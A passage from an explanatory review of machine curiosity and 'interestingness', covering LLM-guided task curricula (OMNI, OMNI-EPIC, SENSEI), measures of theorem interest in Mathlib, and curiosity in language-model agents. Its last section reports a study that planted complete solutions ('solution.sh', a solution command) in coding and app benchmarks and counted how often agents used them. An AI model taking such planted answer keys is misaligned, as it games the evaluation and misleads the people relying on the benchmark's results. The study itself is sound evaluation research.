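4. An agent trains on the task, starting from what an earlier agent learned on a similar one. If it fails, the language model can modify the task for another try.

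The agent is a simulated R2D2 robot that can drive forwards or backwards, turn left or right, jump, or do nothing. In one run, after the robot had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments, the system gave it a bridge with both. After the robot failed to push a box onto a moving platform, the system left pushing out of later platform tasks.

Over that run, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed at six, while the system rejected only one task as uninteresting. The separate check therefore had little effect, and most of the selection must have happened when the language model proposed the tasks. Code written by a language model also determined whether the robot had succeeded. Faldor and colleagues asked 50 people to judge the same attempts, and the people's judgments matched the code's 72.7% of the time. If that rate holds for the whole run, the code may well have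 misjudged several of the 22 outcomes.

Faldor and colleagues also ran OMNI-EPIC for 200 rounds without training a robot, assuming that the robot would learn every task. Starting from three simple tasks, the system produced others involving ball games, deliveries, buttons, levers and moving obstacles. When a text-comparison program placed all the tasks on a grid, OMNI-EPIC's covered a wider range than those from a version without the request for interesting tasks. But each method had only three runs. Even if every OMNI-EPIC run beat every run of the other version, that would happen by luck one time in 20.

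The OMNI-EPIC paper's other measure of progress counts the new tasks that an agent solves and a language model rates as interesting. OMNI-EPIC also scores highest on this measure, but it was the version that used a language model to pick interesting tasks. The result shows that the language model's ratings are fairly consistent, but not that its standard is a good one.

### Turning the judgements into a reward

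OMNI and OMNI-EPIC need tasks described in words, while a robot on its own has only a camera and motors. In *SENSEI*, Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025) therefore showed GPT-4 pairs of images from an agent's early exploration and asked which was more interesting. They then trained a small network to give higher scores to the images GPT-4 chose. The agent also learns to predict these scores, so it can estimate how interesting a situation would be before reaching it.

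A second reward favours uncertainty. The agent has eight copies of a predictor, and this reward is large where they disagree, which suggests that there is something left to learn. In the main robot experiment, the total reward was

- r_interest, if the predicted interest is below the top quarter of recent values
- 0.1 × r_interest + r_uncertainty, if it is in the top quarter

The agent thus goes somewhere interesting first and then tries things out there.

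Sancaktar and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm at a desk with buttons, blocks, a ball, a drawer and a sliding cabinet. Over a million steps, the arm interacted more with most of the objects than it did under two comparison methods, which relied only on uncertainty or prediction error. Each method was run only three times, so the sizes of the differences are only rough estimates. The arm that sought uncertainty mostly stretched itself out in different directions, which was new to the agent but uninteresting to an observer.

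They also tested the method in MiniHack, a dungeon game, where the agent could find a key and open a chest. When they switched off the uncertainty reward, the agent often carried the key to the chest and then hovered around it. Standing beside the chest with the key scored as very interesting, and opening the chest would have ended the game and the reward. So an agent guided only by the language model's judgment of what is interesting often failed to open the chest, which was what made the scene interesting to a person.

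### How people's standards reach the agent

In Crafter, the standard starts with people who wrote about games. It goes into GPT-3 through training, comes out as labels, and ends up in the agent's practice schedule. The researchers add more human judgement at several points along the way, as they do in the other two systems:

| Where it enters | OMNI in Crafter | OMNI-EPIC | SENSEI |
|---|---|---|---|
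| Training data | Human text | Human text | Human text and images |
| Wording of the prompt | Asks for "as many different skills as possible" | Asks for novel, surprising, diverse or worthwhile tasks | For the desk, lists holding, pushing and stacking objects as interesting |
| Examples | Three worked answers, with repeats marked as boring | Three starting tasks | Image pairs preselected by a hand-written rule, for the desk |
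| World | A game with a designed order of tools | A physics simulator and a simple robot | A desk laid out for handling objects, and a dungeon game |
| Evaluation | 15 tasks that the researchers labelled | A language model's verdicts, partly checked by people | Counts of contact with objects and completed tasks |

SENSEI depends heavily on its prompts. For the desk, the prompt lists a retracted or merely outstretched arm as a sign that an image is not interesting. Sancaktar and colleagues then counted contact with objects, which they had told GPT-4 to prefer. They also kept only the 69.7% of 200,000 image pairs for which GPT-4 gave the same answer from two camera angles.

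They tested whether their wording was necessary by having GPT-4 first look at a picture of the desk and describe for itself what would be interesting there. This worked about as well. But GPT-4 described the setting as seemingly designed for testing how robots handle objects, so it had recognised a familiar kind of scene. This version also used the same images, so it probably benefited from the same preselection.

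The training data is the hardest influence to remove. A language model used as a judge may only be reproducing praise found in that data, and *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) raises this doubt about models that rate mathematical results. The same problem arises in Crafter, a game based on Minecraft, because people have written a lot about Minecraft, including which tool to make next.

None of this gives the agents a concern of their own. In Crafter, the agent gets one point for any task it completes, whether GPT-3 labelled it interesting or boring, and never receives the label. In SENSEI, the judgement becomes part of the reward, but it is a score given to a picture based on somebody else's standard. An enactivist would compare it to the robot whose "hunger" was only a label on an input.

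### What teaches a person and what teaches a machine

Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that OMNI works in practice, but they object that it in effect chooses tasks by the question "What would a human want to learn next?" People and artificial systems learn differently and start with different knowledge, so a task that would teach a person a lot may teach a machine nothing, and vice versa. A language model can't solve this by introspection either, because it has no special access to what it is about to learn. In OMNI the mismatch between judge and learner is even greater, because the language model judges tasks for a different and much smaller network.

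One answer is that OMNI also weights tasks by learning progress, which it measures from the agent's own results. A task that teaches the agent nothing therefore gets a low weight, however fascinating people find it. This answers only half of the objection. It doesn't help with tasks that the agent needs but people find boring, because the factor of 0.001 removes them even when the agent is learning from them quickly.

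Zhang and colleagues made a version of Crafter whose task list included synonyms, such as "collect wood" and "gather wood". GPT-3 labelled the synonyms boring, which would be right for a person. But the agent received each task as a code for the words in it, and nothing in the code showed that "gather" and "collect" mean the same thing, so it had to learn each wording from scratch.

OMNI learned 307 tasks in this version, hardly more than the 302 for learning progress alone, while the oracle learned 389. Zhang and colleagues added a note to the prompt that the agent didn't know any language. GPT-3 then labelled the synonyms interesting, and OMNI learned 393 tasks.

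This supports both sides. The human standard failed because the learner wasn't human, as Herrmann and Schmidhuber would predict. But the failure was easy to fix once somebody had noticed it. In a preliminary trial, Zhang and colleagues showed GPT-3 and GPT-4 the agent's different success rates on synonymous tasks, and both changed their labels without being told the reason. Synonyms are an unusually simple case, however, and nobody could tell a model about a difference between people and machines that nobody had thought of.

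A recent method changes the request to the language model. Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, give the model a description of the learner and its training, and ask which tasks would help it with which others. The answers form a network of links, each with a strength between 0 and 1. A task's *downstream potential* D adds up what it could unlock among the tasks that the agent hasn't solved yet:

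D(m) = Σₜ w(t) × (strength of the best path from m to t)

Here w(t) is the importance of task t, and a path's strength is the product of its links, multiplied by a discount for each step. Suppose the link from collecting wood to placing a table is 0.9, the link from the table to a wooden pickaxe is 0.8, and the discount is 0.9 per step. If both later tasks have importance 1, collecting wood gets 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the table and 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9² = 0.58 for the pickaxe, or 1.39 in total. The program raises a task's priority if the agent is making progress on it and it has a high D. Past progress gives no information about tasks the agent has never succeeded at, so the language model also estimates which of those the agent is ready for.

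Pappalardo and colleagues tested this on 256 goals in Craftax, a game in the style of Crafter. The advice helped most when they wanted the agent to learn one particular goal, and the agent made substantial progress on some goals where an agent guided by learning progress alone made little or none. When they wanted the agent to do well on all 256, the gain was modest for an agent that could use only basic actions and larger for one that could reuse skills it had learned. How much the advice helped therefore depended on the learner, as Herrmann and Schmidhuber would expect. But the advice came from a language model that had been told about the learner, so their objection applies more to asking what people like than to asking a language model.

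### Going where people haven't been

Herrmann and Schmidhuber also worry that a system that improves without end will eventually reach subjects about which people have no intuitions, where it is unclear whether a language model could tell a promising direction from a dead end. This problem is harder to fix with a better prompt than their other one.

Faldor and colleagues reply that a learned standard might extend well beyond human data if the model can also see a growing archive of discoveries. This is plausible, since a person with good taste in one field can often recognise a good problem in a new one, and "don't repeat what you can already do" is sensible advice in any world. Faldor and colleagues also searched online for the environments their system had produced and didn't find them. But a task such as getting a robot across a rainbow-coloured bridge isn't far from human experience,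 and they leave it to future research to establish how far the standard extends.

In *A Matter of Interest* (2025), Mishra, Machino and colleagues asked 63 people to rate how interesting they found human-written mathematics competition problems, and compared their average ratings with those of 12 language models. The models' ratings accounted for between 48% and 78% of the variation in the human ones. That is a strong result, since ratings from one half of the people accounted for about 72% of the variation in the other half's.

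They then had three of the models write new problems, threw out the invalid ones, and collected ratings from 30 more people. This time the best model accounted for only about 11% of the variation, which wasn't statistically significant. Models that had matched people closely on the human-written problems did no better than the rest. People still rated the new problems fairly well, averaging around 60 out of 100, so the problems weren't simply dull.

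This is a bad sign for systems like OMNI-EPIC, in which a language model judges tasks that a language model has written. Many of the original problems came from published competitions, so the models may have seen people discuss them. However, the second part of the study was small, and noisy human averages would also weaken the match. The models tested, which include GPT-5, are well behind current ones. Matching human taste is also different from judging what will teach a machine, so a model could do badly here and still be useful to an agent.

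The other reply is that humans and machines might come to agree on what is interesting, and Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that general intelligences of both kinds may eventually do so. One reason to expect this is that some skills and ideas are useful for so many purposes that any capable learner would want them, whatever its body or history. If so, a standard borrowed from people would be roughly the one a machine needed. But Herrmann and Schmidhuber argue that we can't assume today's language models are close to this shared standard, and that a system that needs the standard to become intelligent can't wait until it is intelligent to acquire it.

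### An experiment to separate these views

A simple first test would be to replace the nouns and verbs in Crafter's task list with made-up words. The agent doesn't understand the real words, so its problem would be no harder, but the language model could no longer use what people have written about wood and pickaxes. The test would need some boring tasks that nobody could recognise as boring from the wording, because "collect 7 florp" is clearly a repeat of "collect florp". If OMNI lost its lead over learning progress, the lead had come from human precedent.

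The full experiment needs a simulated world with made-up physics and a way to measure what is worth learning there without asking anybody. One way is to train many copies of the same agent, give each copy extra practice on a different task, and see how quickly it then learns a set of later tasks. This ranks the practice tasks by how much they actually helped. Researchers could compare that ranking with a language model's, with people's and with one based on learning progress, and then repeat everything with a very different kind of agent and in stranger worlds. The views make different predictions:

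- If a borrowed standard extends to new cases, the language model's ranking should keep matching the measured one as the worlds get stranger.
- If Herrmann and Schmidhuber are right about uncharted domains, the language model's ranking should drift away from the measured one, even if it still resembles what people say.
- If general intelligences converge, the measured rankings for different agents should become more alike as the agents become more capable.

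Choosing the later tasks by hand would bring human taste back in, but drawing them at random mostly produces hopeless ones, as it did in the AI2-THOR kitchen. A reasonable compromise would be to draw many at random and keep those that at least one agent eventually learns.

All of this would be feasible. A full Crafter run took Zhang and colleagues about 33 hours on one graphics processor, so one run for each of the 105 learnable tasks would take about a week on 20 processors.

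## Computed interest compared with human choices

A computed measure of interest is easier to test in mathematics than in a world with made-up physics. A program can generate true statements forever (2 + 2 = 4, 2 + 3 = 5 and so on), but hardly any of them are worth a mathematician's time. Mathematicians have left a long record of which statements they chose to name, teach and put at the front of a paper, so researchers can compare the measure with those choices.

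### Taste written by programmers

Early programs that explored mathematics judged what was interesting by rules their programmers had written. *What makes a theorem interesting?* by Silvère Gangloff describes several of these programs. Douglas Lenat's AM (Automated Mathematician) explored elementary set theory and number theory in the 1970s. It rated each concept, for instance by its number of examples or its links to concepts already rated highly, and used the ratings to choose what to explore next. It rediscovered prime numbers this way.

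AM had 243 rules of thumb. Lenat's later program EURISKO could also create, change and rate such rules, for example by narrowing one that had often led to interesting concepts. It still depends on the programmer's taste, though less directly, because it needs a standard for which concepts are interesting before it can identify the rules that led to them.

Simon Colton and colleagues' program HR, from around 2000, built new concepts out of old ones and scored them with short formulas. Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, rewrote five of these formulas for a new system:

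- *Applicability* is the share of known cases that are examples of the concept. Among the numbers from 1 to 100, "even" scores 0.5 and "prime" scores 0.25.
- *Comprehensibility* is 1 divided by the number of steps it took to build the concept. A program might start from multiplication, define "a divides b", count each number's divisors, and then pick out the numbers with exactly two. Primes would take three steps and score 1/3.
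- *Parsimony* is higher for concepts that involve fewer variables.
- *Productivity* is the share of the theory that the program built using the concept.
- *Novelty* is meant to favour concepts whose examples differ from those of other concepts.

It is easy to fool any one of these. "Equal to itself" gets a perfect score for applicability, since every number is an example.

### Searching for a better formula

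Tsoukalas and colleagues wanted the computer to find the formula. Their system has nine rules for making new definitions, four for making conjectures, and an automatic prover. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote short programs that scored each new concept. The system let each program guide its exploration for a minute at a time, kept the programs that did best, and asked the language model for variations on them.

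"Best" meant finding the most items from a list of 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems that Tsoukalas and colleagues had taken from a number theory textbook. These are the average results when the system started with basic arithmetic:

| How the system scored concepts | Textbook items found per run |
|---|---|
| At random | 4.4 |
| HR's five formulas, weighted equally | 5.9 |
| Comprehensibility alone | 8.6 |
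| Programs that GPT-4o wrote in one go, average | 6.5 |
| Programs that GPT-4o wrote in one go, best of 64 | 9.5 |
| Evolved programs, two versions of the search | 22.4 and 24.0 |

The evolved programs were far better than anything a person or a language model wrote in one go, and led the system to powers and prime numbers. But they still scored the concept of equality too highly, which filled the theory with redundant statements.

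The comparison may not be a fair test of HR's novelty formula. As Tsoukalas and colleagues print it, a concept scores higher if it shares its examples with more of the other concepts, which is backwards. If their code has the same error, that could explain why novelty did about as well as chance.

The measure this system learns is only partly independent of what people select, although Gangloff describes it as learned independently, from the system's own exploration. The finished program runs without human examples, but the search kept it because it led to material in a book of problems for training the US Mathematical Olympiad team. The system would have scored zero for developing a beautiful theory that wasn't in the book.

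### What mathematicians single out

Gangloff went to the human record directly, using Mathlib, the main library of mathematics for the proof-checking program Lean. It contains about 237,000 hand-written theorems, each with a proof that a computer has checked. People single out some of these theorems in three ways:

- *Marked*: the documentation at the top of a file lists its main results. There are 3,205 of these.
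- *Listed*: a theorem appears on one of four curated lists, such as a well-known list of 100 famous theorems or an undergraduate curriculum.
- *Named*: the documentation calls the theorem by a name, such as "Fermat's little theorem". There are 1,684 of these, including some false hits such as "auxiliary lemma", but the findings hold for the 1,098 that carry a person's name.

The three groups barely overlap, so they are three fairly separate records of what people thought was important.

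Gangloff then computed 15 features of each theorem that are available as soon as somebody has proved it. Some describe the statement, such as its length, its number of hypotheses and how improbable it is under a language model. Others describe the proof. *Dependency height* is the length of the longest chain of earlier results leading to the theorem. Another measures how widely the proof draws on different subfields. It is 0 if everything the proof uses comes from algebra, and 1 bit if half comes from algebra and half from topology.

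The score of a theorem x is a weighted sum of its features:

I(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + w₁₅φ₁₅(x)

Here φ₁(x) is the theorem's percentile on the first feature within its own subfield, and w₁ is that feature's weight. Gangloff chose the features by hand, fitted the weights to mathematicians' choices, and tested them on files left out of the fitting. The formula is therefore a compact description of human taste, not a standard that a machine arrived at by itself.

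The rival method was a language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which rated each theorem from 0 (a routine lemma) to 9 (a famous landmark). Gangloff removed the theorems' names first and didn't train the model on any of the choices.

Gangloff compared the methods by their AUROC, which is the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen theorem that people singled out a higher score than a randomly chosen one that they didn't. For example, if two singled-out theorems score 9 and 5, and three ordinary ones score 7, 4 and 2, the singled-out theorem scores higher in five of the six pairs (all but 5 against 7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

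| What ranks the theorems | Marked | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of proof divided by length of statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Dependency height | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| How much later results use the theorem | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| All 15 features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language model, shown only the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| All 15 features plus language model | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

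No single feature performs nearly as well as the whole set. Some recent systems use only the ratio of proof length to statement length, but Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is an obvious counterexample, since it takes only a few lines.

The language model was at a disadvantage here because the features include information about the proof. When Gangloff showed it the proofs of about 24,000 theorems, it roughly tied with the features on marked and named theorems and beat them on the curated lists, 0.820 to 0.775. The model also dates from 2024, and current models are much better at mathematics, so the near-tie is weak evidence of how they would compare with the 15 features.

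These numbers are less impressive for a system that has to choose among theorems. At an AUROC of 0.783, the average main result ranks below about 22% of the ordinary theorems in its subfield, or roughly 2,200 of them if there are 10,000. A program that relied on this ranking would waste a lot of time, though much less than one that chose at random.

### Saving work and building on it

Gangloff summarizes three recent theories that, like Schmidhuber's theory of compression progress, explain mathematical interest through compression. Bengio and Malkin (2024) look for short descriptions that are close to many provable statements. Aksenov and colleagues (2026) treat definitions and theorems as abbreviations that can contain other abbreviations. They find that as the nesting gets deeper in Mathlib, the length of a result on the page stays about the same, but its length with every abbreviation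 written out grows exponentially. Barkeshli and colleagues (2026) want a machine that discovers mathematics to justify the results it keeps, for example by how much they shorten other proofs.

The saving is easy to calculate. If a theorem has a statement of length S and a proof of length P, and u other proofs use it, stating it once saves

(u − 1) × P − S

compared with writing its proof out every time. A theorem with a proof of 200 symbols and a statement of 20 that 30 other proofs use would save 29 × 200 − 20 = 5,780 symbols.

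This saving is one of the measures of later use in Gangloff's study, and those measures did worst as a group. Adding them to the 15 features changed the AUROC by at most 0.003. Dependency height, which is close to what Aksenov and colleagues measure, did much better. So in Mathlib, mathematicians seem to single out theorems that depend on a lot of earlier work, rather than those that save the most work later. That makes sense, because the results that save the most work are often small technical lemmas that are widely used but not exciting.

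### How much taste people share

If every group of mathematicians had its own idea of what is interesting, a machine would have to learn each one separately. To check, Gangloff fitted one set of weights to the marked, listed and named theorems together and measured how much each group lost by using it. The share s that survives is

s = (AUROC with shared weights − 0.5) / (AUROC with the group's own weights − 0.5)

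For marked theorems this is (0.758 − 0.5)/(0.783 − 0.5), or 91%. It is 99% for the curated lists and 98% for the named theorems.

That is a lot of agreement, although the shared weights were fitted to data that included some choices of each kind. Gangloff also reports a harsher test, which fits the weights to one group and uses them on another. These weights keep between 73% and 95% on the same scale, and the lowest figure comes from using weights fitted to named theorems to find the main results of a file.

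Giving each subfield, such as algebra or probability, its own weights made the predictions slightly worse. Individual mathematicians do differ in their preferences. Gangloff split the papers of each of about 500 prolific authors into two halves and found that the preferences in the two halves resembled each other four to six times more than those in random papers from the same field. But knowing an author's taste improved the AUROC by only 0.008.

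The shared weights reward a long proof behind a short statement, a deep chain of earlier results, and a proof that draws on several subfields. They penalize statements that a language model predicts poorly. A system rewarded for prediction error would therefore tend to favor the wrong statements, at least if its predictions resembled a language model's. The penalty may be partly due to many of the famous theorems being in the language model's training data.

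The weights partly carry over to two other libraries, Metamath and HOL Light, which different communities wrote in different logical systems. On Metamath's list of 100 famous theorems, the weights from Mathlib scored 0.769, almost as good as weights fitted to Metamath itself. On named results that aren't named after a person, their AUROC was 0.416, which is worse than guessing. Most of these results are elementary facts with simple proofs, such as the commutative law, and people named them because they use them constantly.

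Gangloff avoids calling any of this objective, because mathematicians share much of their education and may simply have learned to admire the same things.

### Knowing the canon

The language model's advantage on curated lists is the study's clearest sign of human precedent. Gangloff first considered whether the model was just recognizing famous statements, but this does not seem to explain the advantage. The model's lead was about the same on every list, whereas recognition should have made it largest on landmark theorems and eliminated it on the undergraduate curriculum. The model also did slightly worse than the features on named theorems.

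Gangloff concludes that the model has learned the *canon*, meaning the results that people teach, survey and list as landmarks. This differs subtly from recognizing famous statements, but both come from reading what people wrote. Studying a theorem and its proof does not tell you whether the theorem is commonly taught.

A more worrying possibility is that the model only recalls text about each result from its training data. Gangloff tested this by having the model pick out the results stated in the introductions of ordinary research papers. It scored 0.674 on papers from 2010 to 2018 and 0.702 on 1,418 papers posted after its release, which can't have been in its training data. If it had relied on memory of the papers, it should have done worse on the newer ones.

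This is good evidence against mere recall, but it doesn't mean the model judges new work better than old. Gangloff attributes the improvement to the newer papers' more complete source files. That explains the improvement in the features (from 0.526 to 0.590) better than the improvement in the model, because the features used the proofs and the model saw only the statements. The newer papers also differ in other ways.

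Even a new paper builds on human precedent. The researchers who wrote it trained in an existing field, picked a problem their colleagues would recognize, and wrote an introduction in the usual style. The model can judge the paper by conventions it learned from thousands of others.

Predicting which results other mathematicians would later use was harder. Gangloff collected sentences in later papers that cite a particular numbered result, such as "Theorem 3.2", and tried to predict which results would get such citations. The features and the model together scored only 0.601. Checking just whether a result appeared in its paper's introduction and whether it was labelled a theorem or a lemma scored 0.625.

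### New definitions

Ranking finished theorems is only part of what a mathematician does. A system exploring on its own would also have to invent concepts, and Gangloff's methods did badly at judging them. Mathlib's documentation marks 2,735 of its 43,306 definitions as main definitions. These are the AUROCs for finding them:

| What ranks the definitions | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Weights fitted to theorems | 0.522 |
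| Language model | 0.549 |
| Features available when someone writes the definition | 0.609 |
| How much later results use the definition | 0.677 |

For definitions, the language model was barely better than guessing, and the best guide was later use, which had hardly mattered for theorems. This is probably because a definition doesn't prove anything. A group, for example, is a set with an operation that obeys a few short rules. Somebody who had never seen group theory would have little reason to prefer those rules to hundreds of other lists of the same length. The definition's value is in the theorems it makes possible, which don't exist yet when somebody proposes it.

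Gangloff also checked whether the form of a definition predicts how much people will use it. For the 7,577 definitions in Mathlib in July 2024, the features did not improve a prediction based on how much people were already using each definition.

This is a serious problem for any system that is supposed to work without precedent. In a new area, the choice of concepts comes first and decides which theorems anyone can state. Human judgement isn't obviously reliable here either. Many mathematicians distrusted negative and imaginary numbers for centuries, until their usefulness became hard to deny.

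### Almost the same theorem

The other failure concerns small differences between statements. It is true that there are infinitely many primes, that there are at least a thousand primes, and that there are infinitely many primes above 50, but a textbook needs only the first of these statements. An exploring program produces many such variants and has to select which one to keep.

Gangloff had a language model write special cases, weaker versions, generalizations and trivial variants of 1,467 theorems that people had singled out, and kept only those that an automatic prover could prove. With the trivial variants removed, features fitted to this task ranked the original theorem first in 62% of cases, compared with 45% for the language-model judge and 26% for random choice.

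Gangloff found that nearly all of this apparent success came from features that measure how surprising the statement is given the text before it in the file. Those features leak the answer, because whoever wrote that text knew which theorem was coming and was leading up to it.

Gangloff removed these features and repeated the test with the trivial variants included. The real theorem now came first in 33% of cases, about the same as the judge's 34%, against 21% for random choice. But the weights reflected how the language model builds its variants, rather than what makes a theorem worth keeping. When Gangloff fitted them without any special cases and then tested them on special cases, they picked the real theorem only 16% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

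Finding and reporting this leak makes the rest of the study more credible. Some of the machine-written generalizations may also have been better than the originals. The test would count choosing one of those as an error, because it treats the theorem people kept as the right answer.

### Asking people directly

The theorems people single out in a library show what they chose but not why, so some researchers ask them directly. Quaresma and Graziani (2026) surveyed experts on what makes a geometry theorem interesting. According to Gangloff, they report six dimensions: simplicity and clarity, surprise, conceptual depth, usefulness, aesthetic value, and historical or pedagogical relevance. A program can compute something like depth from a proof, but it would need information about people to assess historical relevance.

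The study of competition problems by Mishra and colleagues found that language models matched people's average ratings fairly well. One difference the averages hide is that ratings vary much more between people than between repeated ratings by the same model. Mishra and colleagues measured how far, on average, one group's ratings would have to move to match another's. The distance between two halves of the human group was 9.5 points out of 100, while the distance between people and a model was usually around 20. The closest model was Mistral 7B, a small and rather weak one, at 12.4. Pooling the ratings of four models reduced the distance to 9.1.

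The models also seemed more likely than people to equate interest with difficulty. Difficulty ratings accounted for 47% of the variation in interest ratings for the average person, and about 90% or more for the models that reason at length before answering. A system that picked problems this way would probably keep choosing harder ones, whether or not they had any other merit.

An earlier study, *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (Gu and Krenn, 2024), tried this with research ideas across the sciences. GPT-4 wrote ideas for collaborations, and 110 research group leaders at Germany's Max Planck Society rated how interesting 4,451 of them were on a scale from 1 to 5. The most common rating was 1, and about a quarter of the ideas got a 4 or 5. When asked which of two ideas a given scientist would find more interesting, GPT-4o predicted the high ratings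 with an AUROC of 0.67. A small network trained on the ratings reached 0.63.

These models are old now, and the low scores partly reflect how personal the ratings were. The more lasting result is that two human standards, citations and personal interest, conflicted. Gu and Krenn built some of the ideas around pairs of concepts that another program predicted would attract many citations. Scientists rated these ideas slightly lower than ideas built around random pairs, 2.35 against 2.45 on average, although the difference is just short of the usual threshold for significance. Ideas built on concepts that already had many citations had higher predicted impact but interested the scientists less. Anyone building a machine to agree with people would first have to decide whether it should match what they cite or what they enjoy.

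### Whether agreement is the right test

All of these studies treat disagreement with people as an error, which is reasonable if people will read the results. Gangloff argues that pure mathematics exists to build a small framework from which people can recover the rest of mathematics, and that a result is interesting if it deserves a place in that framework. On that view, a machine isn't doing mathematics very well if no mathematician would want its discoveries in the framework, even if it proves many true statements.

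Agreement with human choices is also a sensible minimum. If a system doesn't rate Fermat's Last Theorem as more interesting than a routine lemma, there is little reason to trust its ratings in a field nobody has explored.

AUROC measured against mathematicians' choices is a limited test of whether a system can go beyond people. A system with a perfect score would reproduce what mathematicians already single out, including their blind spots. If it ranked a neglected result far above a famous one, its score would drop by the same amount whether it was wrong or had recognized something mathematicians had missed.

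In *Can LLM generate interesting mathematical research problems?*, Chen and Jiang (2026) had an agent produce 665 research problems in differential geometry. Many turned out to be unknown to experts, but this establishes novelty more than importance, and people again did the checking.

Another way to judge a discovery is by what it makes possible. Gangloff suggests that an exploring system could keep a new definition provisionally and see how well it can state and prove things with it. Researchers could test a definition much as they could test practice tasks in a made-up world, by giving it to one copy of an automatic prover, withholding it from another, and comparing how many theorems each can prove and how long the proofs are.

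As with the practice tasks, choosing the theorems by hand would reintroduce human taste. Including problems from physics or engineering would help, since a better concept there leads to predictions that people can check.

Gangloff points out that even a very fast AI has limited time, so it has to choose what to keep. That gives it a reason to be selective, but it still has nothing at stake, because if it uses all its time on dull theorems, the loss falls on whoever paid for the computers.

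## Curiosity in language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that lets a language model act. The model writes a command, the program runs it, and the result goes into the *context*, which is the text the model reads before it writes its next command. The agent starts with an enormous amount of human precedent, because its model learned from human writing. But it also encounters files, experiments and error messages that nobody has written about. Can these encounters give it interests that it didn't get from human writing?

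The simplest test of an agent's curiosity is to see what it does without a task. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models three times each and told them they had no task and could do what they wanted. GPT-5 and o3 took up projects in all six of their runs. In one, o3 started with ant colonies, invented a search algorithm based on "negative pheromones", and wrote code to test it, although it had no way to run the code. Claude Opus 4.1 philosophized about its own nature in all three of its runs. Grok 4 did something different each time.

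These choices look a lot like interests, but Szeider thinks training on human text is the most plausible explanation. The set-up couldn't have shown much else, because the agents could only save notes and message an operator, which left them almost nothing to encounter. The runs are also weak evidence about whether anything matters to the agents. When Szeider had models rate how much experience the agents had from 1 to 10, the same agent's record could score anywhere from 1 to 9.

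### Five conditions

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that current language-model agents don't explore curiously, but "stochastically". Schmidhuber is one of the co-authors, and the paper adapts the older work on learning progress into five conditions. It proposes tests for the first four:

| Condition | What the agent has to do | Test |
|---|---|---|
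| Predict the environment | Predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions | Compare the predictions with what happens |
| Update from interaction | Improve the predictions during the task, because of what it observes | See if its errors fall more than those of a copy that didn't get the observations |
| Act to learn | Choose actions that it expects to improve its predictions | Offer actions that are equally useful for the task, and see if it prefers the informative one |
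| Retain the improvement | Keep what it learned after the observations have left the context | Clear the context and test its predictions again |
| Choose what to investigate | Decide for itself what to predict | |

An agent that meets the first four is curious within a domain that somebody gave it. Open-ended curiosity, where nobody has told the agent what to investigate, also requires the fifth.

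The argument depends on the difference between sampling from a fixed model and changing the model. Training sets a language model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it turns a context into probabilities for the next word. An agent can get more varied answers from the same weights by picking unlikely words more often, or by generating many answers and keeping the best. Suppose the model has a 2% chance of proposing the right hypothesis. An agent that samples 100 times has an 87% chance of getting it at least once, but if nothing else changes, the chance on the next attempt is still 2%.

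Amayuelas and colleagues compare two agents investigating a new material and count only the second as curious. The first generates many hypotheses, tests them in arbitrary order and adds the failures to its context. The second keeps several competing hypotheses, works out what each predicts for the possible experiments, and runs the most informative one.

This excludes some systems that sound curious. Certain training methods give a model a "curiosity" bonus for writing responses to which it assigns low probability, but the bonus measures the model's own output, not the world. The agent Voyager saves programs for skills that have worked and reuses them later, but nothing in it predicts its surroundings, so it can't look for places where its predictions are poor.

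None of the five conditions is about having anything to lose, so an agent could meet all of them and the question of concern would still be open.

### Ignoring the answer

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested whether agents look into a useful surprise when they come across one. In three standard sets of tasks, they put the complete solution to each task where the agent would probably find it. In Terminal-Bench (command-line jobs) and SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software bugs), the solution was in a file called "solution.sh" in the working folder. In AppWorld (everyday jobs such as sending messages), they added a command described as returning the complete solution to the task.

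The study tested three models, with ten attempts at each task. An agent counted as having used the solution if it ran any command that mentioned it, even just to read it.

| Tasks | Runs in which the agent came across the solution | Runs in which it used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6.3% |

In AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b saw the command's description in 97.5% of its runs and used the command in 0.5%, yet it failed at 57% of its attempts.

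On Terminal-Bench, two of the three models tested by Engländer and colleagues came across the solution in about 79% of runs and used it in about half of all runs, so they used it in roughly 63% of the runs where they had seen it. The paper's claim that agents ignore the solutions they discover in most runs is true only of the third model, gpt-oss-120b.

One objection is that the agents were right to ignore the file. They had a task to do, and a file called "solution.sh" looks like an answer key that an honest worker would leave alone. An assistant that investigated every odd file would also annoy its users.

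The evidence is mostly against this. Engländer and colleagues used a language model to check what the agents wrote in the three turns after each sighting. They found no cases where an agent suspected a trap, and at most 5% where an agent said it preferred its own approach. Usually the agent didn't mention the solution at all, or named it only in passing. An agent could avoid cheating without writing down why, so this doesn't rule out deliberate avoidance. But on Terminal-Bench, renaming the file to "README.md", a name that doesn't suggest an answer key, made no difference. Prompting gpt-oss-120b, when the file first appeared, to reflect on whether anything it had seen was relevant raised its use of the file from 37% to 53% of runs.

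This looks more like inattention than good behaviour. It also isn't quite a lack of curiosity in the sense of Amayuelas and colleagues. The solution was relevant to the assigned task, so even an agent with no interests of its own had good reason to open it. A curious agent would also look into things that don't help with the task, and the experiment doesn't test for that.

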